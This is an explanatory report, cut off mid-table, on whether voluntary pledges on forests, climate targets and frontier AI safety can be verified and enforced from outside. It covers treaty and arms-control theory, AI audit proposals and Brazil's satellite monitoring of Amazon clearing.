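# Can promises on forests, emissions and frontier AI safety be checked from outside?

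## What was promised, and what it takes to check a promise

Governments and large companies often publicly promise to act on problems that no country can solve alone. Most of these promises are voluntary, and no court will enforce them. Their force comes from outsiders who compare what the signatories promised with what they did.

International summits have produced promises on forests, on greenhouse gas emissions and, since 2023, on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Satellites photograph forest clearing, and countries calculate their emissions with a common, if imperfect, method. But most of the work of making an AI model safe happens inside the company that trains it, where outsiders see little. If nobody can enforce a promise that outsiders cannot check, the AI promises start at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on what the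 signatories promised and on what verification requires. Verifying a promise means establishing whether it was kept, using evidence the promisor does not control.

### The forest pledges

At COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, more than 140 leaders committed to work together to "halt and reverse forest loss and land degradation by 2030". By January 2022, the UK government's *World leaders summit on ‘Action on forests and land use’* listed 145 endorsers, including the European Union. The signatories have about 90% of the world's forests and include Brazil, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

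Hoppe and Scheewel (2026, *Glasgow Declaration on Forests and Land-use*, a review for the NewClimate Institute) count the pledge as the third global initiative of its kind, after the Bonn Challenge of 2011 and the New York Declaration on Forests of 2014. Signatories of the New York Declaration had promised to halve the loss of natural forest by 2020 and to end it by 2030.

Companies also made promises at Glasgow. More than 30 financial institutions, with $8.7 trillion in assets, committed to stop investing in activities that drive deforestation for farm commodities. Twelve large traders of palm oil, beef, soy and similar goods said they would publish a shared plan within a year. Many firms have their own no-deforestation pledges, promising not to produce or buy goods from newly cleared land. In Global Canopy's *Forest 500 data shows regulation is driving corporate action on deforestation*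 (2026), a yearly assessment of 500 influential companies, 146 had pledges for every relevant commodity they produce or source and 168 had no pledge at all. Since the previous assessment, fourteen companies, including Nike, had dropped a pledge, weakened its wording or left a certification scheme.

### The climate targets

Under the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, each country sets its own target in a national plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new plan every five years. The treaty obliges countries to submit these plans, pursue policies towards their targets and report their emissions, but not to meet the targets. Some plans also contain forest targets. Colombia's, which Hoppe and Scheewel describe, has a deforestation target of 50,000 hectares a year for 2030.

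A company with a net-zero target promises to cut its emissions close to zero by some year, commonly 2050, and to balance the remainder by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Some targets cover only the company's own buildings, vehicles and electricity, while others also include the emissions of its suppliers and customers, which are by far the larger part for an oil company or a car maker.

### The AI summits

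At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The most detailed promises came six months later in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, along with Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has listed more organisations since February 2025.

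AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Under Outcome 1 the companies promise to identify, assess and manage risks. They will assess a model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training; set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable; explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds; and keep investing in their ability to do so. Under Outcome 2 they accept accountability for following through and will assign roles and resources for this inside the company. Outcome 3 covers openness with governments and the public. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, which sets out its policy on tests, thresholds and responses, before the next summit, in France.

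Paragraphs IV and VII matter most for checking. In paragraph IV the companies promise to set out processes for going further with a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In the extreme, they commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot bring the risk down. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and does its own assessment. In paragraph VII the companies promise public transparency about all of this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The text names no one other than the company to decide what is disproportionate. Companies should still share fuller information with trusted actors such as their home governments, again as appropriate.

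At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 nations and the EU set out to develop shared risk thresholds that companies would not write alone, in time for the Paris summit (Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*). The Paris summit, in February 2025, instead produced a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed it, but Business Standard (2025) noted that the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

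The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced a looser text that more governments endorsed. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, including the United States and China, but they mostly only "take note of" voluntary platforms and guidelines. Frontier companies also committed there to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), the usage data is due by the next summit. In Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security risks in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome.

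### Outcome, process and conditional commitments

These promises differ in what counts as breaking them. An outcome commitment is a promise about a result, such as hectares cleared or tonnes emitted. A process commitment is a promise about how an organisation will act. A conditional commitment binds its maker only if some condition is met.

| Promise | Type | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow declaration | Outcome | Forest loss that continues after 2030 |
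| Corporate no-deforestation pledge | Outcome | Goods from newly cleared land in the company's supply |
| National target under the Paris Agreement | Outcome, with process duties to plan and report | Emissions above the target in the target year |
| Corporate net-zero target | Outcome | Emissions left unbalanced in the target year |
| Seoul: publish a framework, assess risks | Process | No framework, or a release without an assessment |
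| Seoul, paragraph IV | Conditional | Going ahead with a model whose risk exceeds the threshold |
| New Delhi: usage data, language testing | Process | No usage data by the next summit |

An outsider can judge an outcome commitment without knowing anything about the promisor's meetings or motives, but may have to wait years to do so. Nobody can strictly break the Glasgow pledge before 2030, and most of the executives who announced a net-zero target for 2050 will have left by then. Process commitments can fail much sooner, and some are easy to check because the process ends in a public document, such as a company's safety framework. Checking whether the company follows the framework requires internal records.

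Paragraph IV is harder for an outsider to check than any other promise in the table. To find a breach, someone must establish both that the model's risk crossed the threshold and that the company went ahead anyway. Until a model crosses a threshold, a company that intends to stop will behave exactly like one that doesn't, so years of apparent compliance are little evidence of what either would do.

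### From promise to enforcement

Enforcement, meaning any bad consequence for breaking a promise, is the last step in a sequence. Suppose a soy trader has promised to buy nothing from land cleared after 2020.

1. There must be a testable rule. The trader has to state what counts as forest, what counts as clearing, and from what date.
2. There must be an observation. Someone other than the trader has to see that trees have gone.
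3. There must be attribution, which ties the event to the promisor: this plot belongs to that farm, and that farm sold soy to the trader.
4. There must be a judgement against a baseline. Someone has to compare the land with its state in 2020 and decide whether the difference amounts to a breach.
5. There must be a consequence. A buyer, an investor, a regulator or a court has to make the breach cost something.

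Each step depends on the one before it, so a failure at any step stops the ones after it. The forest pledges have had problems at several steps.

After COP26 an Indonesian official called the forest commitment "unfair" and said the country would aim for no net loss by 2030 rather than a complete stop to deforestation. Gross loss counts every hectare cleared, while net loss subtracts new growth elsewhere. Hoppe and Scheewel cite modelling by Gasser and colleagues (2022) in which signatories' forests turn from a source of carbon into a sink before 2030 if gross loss ends, but not until around 2050 if only net loss ends. Under a net target, a satellite image of a cleared hillside cannot show by itself that a government broke its promise, because the government can point to trees planted elsewhere.

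Even careful monitoring can fail to show who is responsible for a missed target. Global Forest Review's *Deforestation and Restoration Targets Tracker*, a project of the World Resources Institute, uses satellite data to measure forest loss worldwide. It can show that the world is missing its target, but it cannot attribute the loss to particular companies or policies.

The choice of baseline can by itself change the verdict on a promise, so a government with an interest in the answer can choose among several accurate figures. Global Forest Review compares each year with average annual deforestation in 2018–2020. If that average is 100, reaching zero in 2030 means losing ten points a year, so deforestation in 2025 should have been 50. It was about 83, which is 17% below the baseline but roughly 70% above the required path. Deforestation here means permanent conversion of forest to another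 use, which the analysts estimate with a proxy. Their measure of all tree cover loss, which includes fires and harvested plantations, was 3% above the baseline in 2025, and the loss of humid tropical primary forest was 11% above it. Hoppe and Scheewel, whose figures end in 2024, found global deforestation no lower than at the launch in 2021. The next assessment reported that deforestation fell 15% in 2025, to seven million hectares, the steepest fall since the benchmark period, but also that the accumulated shortfall against the path to 2030 was 10.7 million hectares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Forest Loss Slows Sharply, Yet World Remains Far Behind 2030 Pledge* (2026).

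On the day of the announcement, the campaign group Global Witness objected that it was unclear how anyone would hold governments and financial institutions to their new pledges. In *COP26 Glasgow Leaders’ Declaration on Forests and Land Use* (2021), it called this the fatal flaw of similar past commitments.

The Seoul commitments have different strengths. Attribution is usually simple, since a company releases its model under its own name. The commitments also include a rule of sorts, and the signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But each company writes its own rule, most of the relevant observations happen on its premises, and it judges its own result. The text sets no penalty for a breach.

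### When breaking a promise pays

A simple calculation, which the economist Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968, connects these steps to behaviour. Let G be what the promisor gains by breaking the promise, F the penalty if outsiders establish the breach, and p the probability that they do. The threat deters a breach when

p × F > G.

Suppose clearing a tract of forest brings in 100 and the penalty is 1,000. The chance of detection, p, must then exceed 100/1,000, or 10%, for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. If the gain rises to 500, p must exceed 50%.

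The probability p is the chance that the rule, the observation, the attribution and the judgement all hold up. In an invented example, the rule is clear, a satellite spots 95% of clearings, investigators trace 30% of those to a company, and half of the traced cases hold up when baselines are disputed. Then p is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 14%, and the expected penalty of 143 exceeds the gain from clearing. If investigators can trace only 20%, p falls to 9.5%, the expected penalty falls to 95, and clearing becomes profitable, even though the satellite still spots 95% of clearings.

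Mistaken accusations also weaken the threat, even when most companies that break their promises are caught. If honest companies face the penalty with probability q, breaking the promise raises the risk of a penalty by only p − q, and the condition becomes (p − q) × F > G. With p at 14% and q at 5%, breaking the promise adds only 90 to the expected penalty, so it is profitable again.

For most of the promises in the table, the only penalty is damage to reputation. Suppose a known breach would lose the promisor 150 in business and investment, while the gain from breaching is still 100. Then p must now exceed 67%, a level that few monitoring systems reach for conduct the promisor wants to hide. If the reputational loss is only 80, p would have to exceed 125%, so even perfect monitoring would not deter a breach without a larger penalty or a smaller gain. Reputational losses are also hard to predict,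 because they depend on whether the people who learn of the breach care about it, and they probably shrink when many signatories miss the same target.

A voluntary promise is also weak because its maker can withdraw it. Suppose a company gains 100 by breaking its promise, the reputational penalty is 150, and p, the chance of detection, has reached 80%. The expected penalty is then 120, so a secret breach is not worthwhile. But if openly dropping the promise brings a penalty of only 40 in bad press, the company comes out 60 ahead, however good the monitoring is. The 14 companies that backtracked on forests may have reasoned this way, though Global Canopy's count does not establish their motives. The Seoul signatories kept a milder version of this option by reserving the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons.

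## Three answers to whether AI safety promises are harder to enforce

Few authors have compared AI safety promises with both forest and climate promises. Most of the relevant arguments come from work on narrower subjects, such as arms control, audits of AI companies, or why states keep their treaties. These arguments support three answers. The first is that AI safety promises are harder to enforce by their nature, because they concern conduct and judgement inside companies. The second is that they are harder only for now, because the means to check them are unfinished. The third is that checking is not the main problem, since governments and companies also break promises openly when they face no consequences.

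### The difficulty is structural

A forest pledge is about land, and a climate target is about gases that come mostly from burning fuel, which companies buy and sell in known amounts. An AI safety promise is mostly about what a company's staff do and how they judge risk. The structural argument has three premises:

1. The conduct that the promises cover happens inside companies, and much of it leaves no trace outside.
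2. Outsiders have no instrument that measures whether a risk is acceptable, or whether a company judged it carefully.
3. Access deep enough to settle these questions would expose trade secrets and information that attackers could use.

If all three hold, a company has good reason to refuse the only kind of inspection that could establish whether it kept its promise.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, describes AI agreements between states as extremely difficult to verify because development happens in software. Developers can copy and modify a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and they can train models in secret. This overstates the difficulty for the largest models, which need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, both hard to hide. But finding the data centre doesn't reveal whether the company tested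 the model for dangerous abilities, or what it did with the results.

Paperwork may not help much either. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that laws now demand. It also distinguishes what satisfies a law from what can be verified, since a company can comply with its own statement, its documents or an internal review, but an independent verifier would struggle to check the claim behind them.

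This can happen even when the promisor is honest. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, on its traditional reading, prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from testing components of a space-based missile defence, which the Reagan administration wanted to develop. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), the administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to review each proposed test against an intricate set of internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously and cleared the tests, usually because of power limits or other design features that the testers knew about but outsiders could not necessarily see. The rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. An AI company that sets its own risk threshold and clears its own model is in a similar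 position, although the Seoul signatories promised to publish their rules.

The argument that inspection exposes too much comes from the study of arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on weapons when agreed limits would leave them all better off. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But a visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack the base.

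Their model has one state that might secretly build a weapon and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future payoffs, the builder keeps to a deal only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λW − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme produces the weapon in a given period, after which everyone knows about it. τ is the chance that the monitor detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race, and so the most the builder can lose by getting caught. W is how much better off the builder would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the programme's cost. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

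With invented values of 20 for S, 10% for λ, 100 for W and 2 for k, the expected gain is 8, so the chance of getting caught must reach 40%. That requires τ to be at least 33%. If the weapon is more decisive and W is 150, τ must be at least 61%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The security requirement also sets a maximum on how much inspections can reveal. If inspections good enough to push τ above 50% would reveal so much that the monitor would rather attack than keep the deal, the states can agree to ban the weaker weapon but not the more decisive one. Without that maximum, a deal is always possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the builder can open itself up as far as necessary. So hidden conduct makes a promise unenforceable only if opening up enough to verify it would leave the builder too exposed to attack.

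Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in several real negotiations. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections so never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which they could monitor through espionage, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections.

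Coe and Vaynman expect a milder conflict where civilian firms own the sites and few other secrets are kept near what is being inspected. AI companies meet only the first condition. The evidence about a model's safety is kept with their training methods and weights, and a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could itself help an attacker. But in the arms-control model the inspector is also the rival, whereas an AI company can admit an assessor who doesn't compete with it. The company then has more reason to fear a leak than the assessor's own use of what it learns. This makes the conflict less severe than between hostile states, though it doesn't remove it.

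Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the argument to AI, but to an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs, not to company pledges. In his account, a state that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival then demands more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better technology doesn't necessarily break this cycle, because the tools that detect a breach also extract more from innocent data. Even reports that confirm only total computing use might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) made the general point that technology that improves monitoring can make arms control harder to achieve.

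Daley proposes designing monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from the secrets around it, and so that the inspected party can confirm what the monitor collected. He calls this filterability. He admits that it is conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.

### Observability is built

People had to create the systems that check forest and climate promises, even though such promises look naturally easier to check than AI safety promises. Governments had to agree on a way to calculate emissions before anyone could compare their totals. Satellite images became useful against illegal clearing only once someone had organised them. MapBiomas, a Brazilian non-profit, uses maps that divide the country into 9.6 billion parcels of 30 by 30 metres, according to Context, a news site.

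Nuclear testing has a similar history. In early 1963, Daley recounts, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They did not reach agreement, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. A Group of Scientific Experts later spent two decades developing and trying out methods that became part of the verification system for a comprehensive ban. If AI follows the same course, today's opacity reflects an early stage of development. But Daley warns that AI governance can't wait two decades.

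There is also more hope for enforcing AI safety promises because there are few frontier developers to watch, and other industries already let outsiders examine their secrets.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international oversight could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, because frontier training depends on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. He also notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods under the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could also use chips as leverage by letting only developers that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of them.

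By contrast, someone investigating forest clearing may have to trace soy or beef through many farms and traders. But Belfield's argument depends on the most capable models continuing to need far more computing power than others, and he says his proposals would be much less compelling if that changed. The argument is also stronger on finding the companies than on checking their conduct, because chips and power lines can reveal a training run but not whether the developer took its test results seriously.

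In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept much of the structural argument. They write that many details of safety and security are legitimately confidential, so publishing more cannot by itself create justified trust. But they point out that financial auditors, potential buyers of a company and security testers routinely see sensitive information under controlled terms. They propose giving independent auditors deep and secure access to non-public information so they can verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against relevant standards.

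Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend that frontier AI audits start at level 1, the best of current practice. Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company, so for now audits are better suited to finding mistakes than lies. This seriously limits their use in deterring a company that intends to cheat, though Brundage and colleagues expect research and pilot audits to reduce the problem.

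California has already put part of this approach into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on putting the law into practice, calls it a critical first step but says California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. The law improves on the Seoul commitments by involving someone other than the company in the checking, but how well this works depends on the evaluators.

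Research on agreements between states offers more tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, notes their strong precedent, and finds that they can verify claims about development practices. Staff know things that no sensor on a chip could detect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists safety testing among the things that outsiders might confirm, provided they do not compromise a system's security or proprietary information. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative conclude that some possible AI agreements are roughly as verifiable as past agreements about sensitive information. They think the main limit is whether the state sharing the information considers the risk of misuse tolerable. This limit is similar to Coe and Vaynman's maximum,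 so the disagreement is partly about where that maximum lies.

A system of checks also has to cover every part of a promise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes six layers of verification, notes that a rational cheat will break the rule where detection is least likely. If monitors have a 90% chance of finding a hidden data centre but a 10% chance of noticing a skipped safety test, a cheat will skip the test and have about a 10% chance of being caught.

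Some of the present secrecy may also be unnecessary. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises that the US government had secured from 2023 onwards. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, but it was 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have good security, since it may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Even so, Wang and colleagues think that companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. If so, outsiders could learn a good deal more before transparency conflicts with the need for secrecy. They also criticise the promises for including no monitoring mechanism.

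### Penalties matter more than observation

Even perfect monitoring can't deter a breach that earns the promisor more than the penalty costs. People who put penalties first think this is usual for voluntary promises, whatever the subject.

Gillian Caldwell, then chief climate officer at the US Agency for International Development, said much the same about climate promises. She told a forum in Oxford that "in most cases, there really is no accountability", Context reported. She said that only Colombia had written its Paris plan into law, and that other governments answered only to public opinion and pressure from partner countries. In Brazil, by contrast, MapBiomas passes its evidence to prosecutors and a state-controlled bank, which can respond with fines, lawsuits and refused loans.

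Scholars of treaties have long disagreed about how much penalties matter. Chayes and Chayes, who represent what critics call the managerial school, assume that states tend to keep their treaties, though they concede that nobody could test this statistically. They argue that officials save effort by following an established rule instead of recalculating their interests every time, that states negotiate treaties to suit those interests, and that states feel bound by law. When states fall short, the usual reasons are ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time that social and economic change takes. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide, for example, has to change how power stations and drivers behave, which requires new laws, competent officials and money. Punishment is hard to organise and does little to solve these problems. The school prefers clearer rules, practical help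 and more transparency, partly because a high chance of discovery can deter cheating even without sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance is generally good but dispute the reason. States may have good records because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. As an analogy, they describe a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because orchestras with few rehearsals make no more mistakes than others. She has missed that the under-rehearsed orchestras now play easier pieces. They define the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it, and argue that deeper promises need stronger enforcement.

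In one model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each side threatens two periods of retaliation against cheating. But even a threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

Some evidence from outside the model supports the pattern. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) found a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of cooperation and the extent of enforcement across a set of environmental agreements. This counts against the idea that enforcement is irrelevant, but it doesn't establish that enforcement causes deeper cooperation, since states that already want to cooperate closely may be more willing to accept penalties.

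Downs and colleagues also give a case in which better observation might not have been enough. There were many violations of the naval treaty that the great powers agreed in Washington in the early 1920s. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, so poor observation was part of the problem. But domestic politics also made it harder to respond to violations that American officials knew about or suspected. Downs and colleagues conclude that transparency matters mainly through the reaction it provokes.

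Chayes and Chayes give an example that suggests the same. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed certain radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought the lack of reaction contributed to the Soviet decision to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border.

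The AI promises vary greatly in depth. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks in 2023, so the Seoul promise to publish one required little more of them. The promise to stop developing a model whose risk is too high is much deeper, and Downs and colleagues' theory predicts that enforcing it would take a much larger penalty.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments by frontier AI companies have the weakest institutional design of the arrangements it examines. The companies revise their commitments unilaterally. When one weakens its standards, its competitors have a reason to follow, and no outside mechanism takes over if a company's internal governance fails. Perfect observation alone would not fix these problems.

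The managerial view applies only partly to AI. Ambiguity is clearly a problem, since the Seoul text repeatedly says "as appropriate" and companies have no common threshold for a dangerous capability. Clearer wording could prevent some breaches without penalties. Capacity may matter too, because the science of measuring AI risk is young. But Chayes and Chayes base their presumption of good faith largely on legal obligation and years of negotiation between governments, and a voluntary pledge that a company can rewrite has neither.

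### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether a company can prove that it followed its safety rules without revealing its secrets. If the structural argument is right, companies will keep refusing deep access, or will grant it and regret it after leaks. If observability can be built, companies should grant deeper access and leaks should stay rare.

Even with full access, two competent assessors might disagree about whether a model's risk crossed a threshold. Frequent disagreement would support the claim that outsiders lack an instrument for measuring risk. But experts also dispute forest baselines, and AI assessors shouldn't be held to a higher standard than forest monitors.

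The comparison also depends on how well outsiders can check forest and climate promises. If investigators can rarely link cleared forest to a company, or if emissions totals are unreliable, AI safety promises are at less of a disadvantage than they seem, even if outsiders can see very little of a developer's work.

If governments and companies usually faced only small penalties for well-documented failures on forests and emissions, better evidence about AI developers would probably achieve little without new penalties. But regulators and courts may sometimes have held back because the evidence was too weak to use, rather than because they were unwilling to act. In those cases, better observation could have led to a penalty.

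## How far satellites can check a promise to stop clearing forest

Anyone can download free images of almost any forest on Earth, taken by satellites that no landowner controls. This is the main reason forest pledges look easier to check than AI safety promises. Brazil is a good place to test that impression because its National Institute for Space Research (INPE) has mapped clearing in the Amazon every year since 1988 in a survey called PRODES. Banks and commodity buyers check farms against PRODES, so its gaps can affect their decisions.

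### From an image to a cleared plot

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, each recording how much light a patch of ground reflects at several wavelengths. Healthy leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light and little red light, while bare soil reflects a different mix, so a pixel's values change when the trees are cleared. A pixel covers 30 by 30 metres on the American Landsat satellites, INPE's main source for the Amazon until 2023, and 10 by 10 metres on the European Sentinel-2 satellites. A hectare contains about 11 Landsat pixels or 100 Sentinel-2 pixels, so small clearings are much easier to see in Sentinel-2 images.

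Sharp images don't help if cloud covers the forest whenever the satellite passes. A single Landsat satellite returns to the same place only every 16 days, and cloud used to hide some parts of the Amazon from PRODES for several years in a row. Between 2000 and 2024 an average of 266,165 square kilometres a year, an area larger than the United Kingdom, went unobserved, according to INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025). INPE now builds each image from the clearest pixels of a 16-day period and fills the remaining gaps with radar from the Sentinel-1 satellites. Radar sends out microwave pulses that pass through cloud and records their echo, which differs between forest and bare ground. Since 2024 this method has left no gaps in the areas that INPE analyses first each year, where about 95% of the previous year's clearing took place.

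Analysts then look for newly cleared forest. Almeida, Amaral and colleagues (2026) describe INPE's procedure in *O uso dos dados do Prodes para avaliar a conformidade ambiental*. For each place, analysts use an image from the current year and images from the two years before. They outline each patch that has lost its forest since the previous year, judging by changes in colour, texture, shape and context. A mask hides all the land that earlier maps recorded as cleared, so they cannot count the same patch twice. A senior auditor then reviews the whole map.

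Finally, the official Amazon deforestation rate includes only clearings of more than 6.25 hectares. This threshold dates from the years when analysts traced clearings from printed images at a scale of 1:250,000, on which 6.25 hectares covers one square millimetre. INPE can now map clearings of one hectare, but it keeps the old threshold so that each year's rate remains comparable with those since 1988.

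These conventions keep the series consistent but leave gaps. Forest that has regrown on land cleared 20 years ago can be cut again without appearing in the survey. When analysts find a clearing they missed in an earlier year, they put it in a separate layer because they cannot date it precisely. Almeida and colleagues advise against using that layer to judge a farm, so an owner whose clearing is missed at first may never be held responsible for it.

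### Surveys, alerts and global maps

An annual survey comes too late to stop clearing in progress, so INPE also runs DETER, an alert system based on more frequent but coarser images. DETER directs enforcement officers, while PRODES, the annual survey, supplies the official total (Superinteressante, *Desmatamento na Amazônia e no Cerrado cai para o menor nível*, 2026). Early DETER images had pixels 250 metres wide and covered the region almost daily. In a later version with 56-metre pixels, clearings smaller than 25 hectares made up 80% of the detections and 45% of the mapped area. The older system would have missed much of this clearing.

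Elsewhere, many analysts rely on the Global Forest Change maps, which Matthew Hansen and colleagues at the University of Maryland began in 2013. Software classifies Landsat images the same way across the world and records where tree cover was lost. This gives outsiders a figure that doesn't depend on the government concerned. But the maps don't show whether the trees were natural forest or a plantation, or what will happen to the land next.

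Newer alert systems can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. GLAD, another Maryland system, mainly uses optical images, while RADD uses Sentinel-1 radar to find disturbance in humid tropical forest under cloud. In Brazil, MapBiomas gathers alerts from GLAD, DETER and several regional systems, and adds PRODES clearings that the alerts missed. Its analysts inspect every alert on images with pixels of 3.7 and 10 metres. They discard false alarms, such as a plantation harvest or a seasonal change in the leaves, and record the reason. For each confirmed clearing, they obtain one image from before and one from after, which a prosecutor or a bank can examine.

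| System | Timing | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| PRODES | Yearly | Complete removal of primary forest in the Amazon, above 6.25 hectares for the official rate |
| DETER | Frequent alerts | Early signs of clearing and forest damage |
| Global Forest Change | Yearly | Loss of tree cover from any cause |
| MapBiomas alerts | Continuous, with a check of each alert | Confirmed clearing of native vegetation |

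### How often the maps are wrong

A map of forest loss can flag forest that is still standing and miss forest that is gone, so correcting its total requires both error rates. If a map flags 1,000 square kilometres of loss, and checks on a random sample show that 10% of that area is still forest, then 900 square kilometres of the loss is real. If the map also misses 15% of all true loss, those 900 square kilometres are 85% of the true loss, and the corrected area is 900/0.85, or about 1,059 square kilometres.

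The two errors nearly cancel in this example, so the raw total is close to the corrected area despite the map's mistakes, but they may not cancel the next year. Suppose the map then flags 950 square kilometres, an apparent fall of 5%, but misses 25% of true loss because more people are clearing small patches. The corrected area is 950 × 0.9/0.75, or 1,140 square kilometres, so clearing rose by about 8%.

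False alarms become a bigger problem as a country's forest clearing approaches zero, the level the Glasgow signatories promised to reach by 2030. Many false alarms come from harvests, dry seasons or cloud shadow, which continue when clearing stops. If true loss in the example fell to 50 square kilometres and the map still wrongly flagged 100, it would show about 143 square kilometres of loss, 70% of it false. Confirming that clearing has almost ended would require close inspection of individual sites.

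Published accuracy figures often don't answer these questions. INPE's *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026) reports a headline overall accuracy of 98.8% for the Amazon, give or take 0.4 points. A laboratory at the Federal University of Goiás calculated this by testing the 2022 map at 1,495 sample points. For the Cerrado, the savanna south-east of the Amazon, the figure is 94.3%. But because clearing is rare, a map can miss much of it and still have high overall accuracy. In a region of 100,000 square kilometres with 1,059 square kilometres of true loss, a blank map that showed no clearing would score almost 99%. The map in the first example would be wrong about only 259 square kilometres and would score 99.7%, although it misses 15% of the loss.

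The university designed its sample to catch both kinds of error, which makes it much more useful than a simple random sample of the forest. But an investigator can't tell from the 98.8% figure how likely a particular flagged plot is to still be forest.

INPE also points out that of the 6.5 million clearings it recorded between 2001 and 2024, users had contested only 683. It removed 2.48% of the contested clearings, or about 17, and changed the dates of 43%. This is reassuring about false accusations, at least for owners who know how to complain. It is little help in judging how many clearings the map missed, because nobody asks for a review of those. The corrected dates matter too, because many rules depend on whether an owner cleared land before or after a particular day.

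A map can also get the total area roughly right but the locations wrong. MapBiomas (2026) reports that its land-cover map of Brazil is 93.4% accurate for the broadest categories. It attributes 5.0 points of the error to land mapped in the wrong place and 1.5 points to wrong total areas. Location errors partly cancel out across a country, so they matter less for checking a national target than for accusing a particular farmer.

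### Why the totals differ

Two accurate sources can report very different areas of forest loss for the same year because they count different events. The invented district below loses tree cover on 100 square kilometres in a year.

| Event | Tree cover loss | Permanent conversion | Gross clearing of primary forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest burns and begins to regrow | 30 | 0 | 0 |
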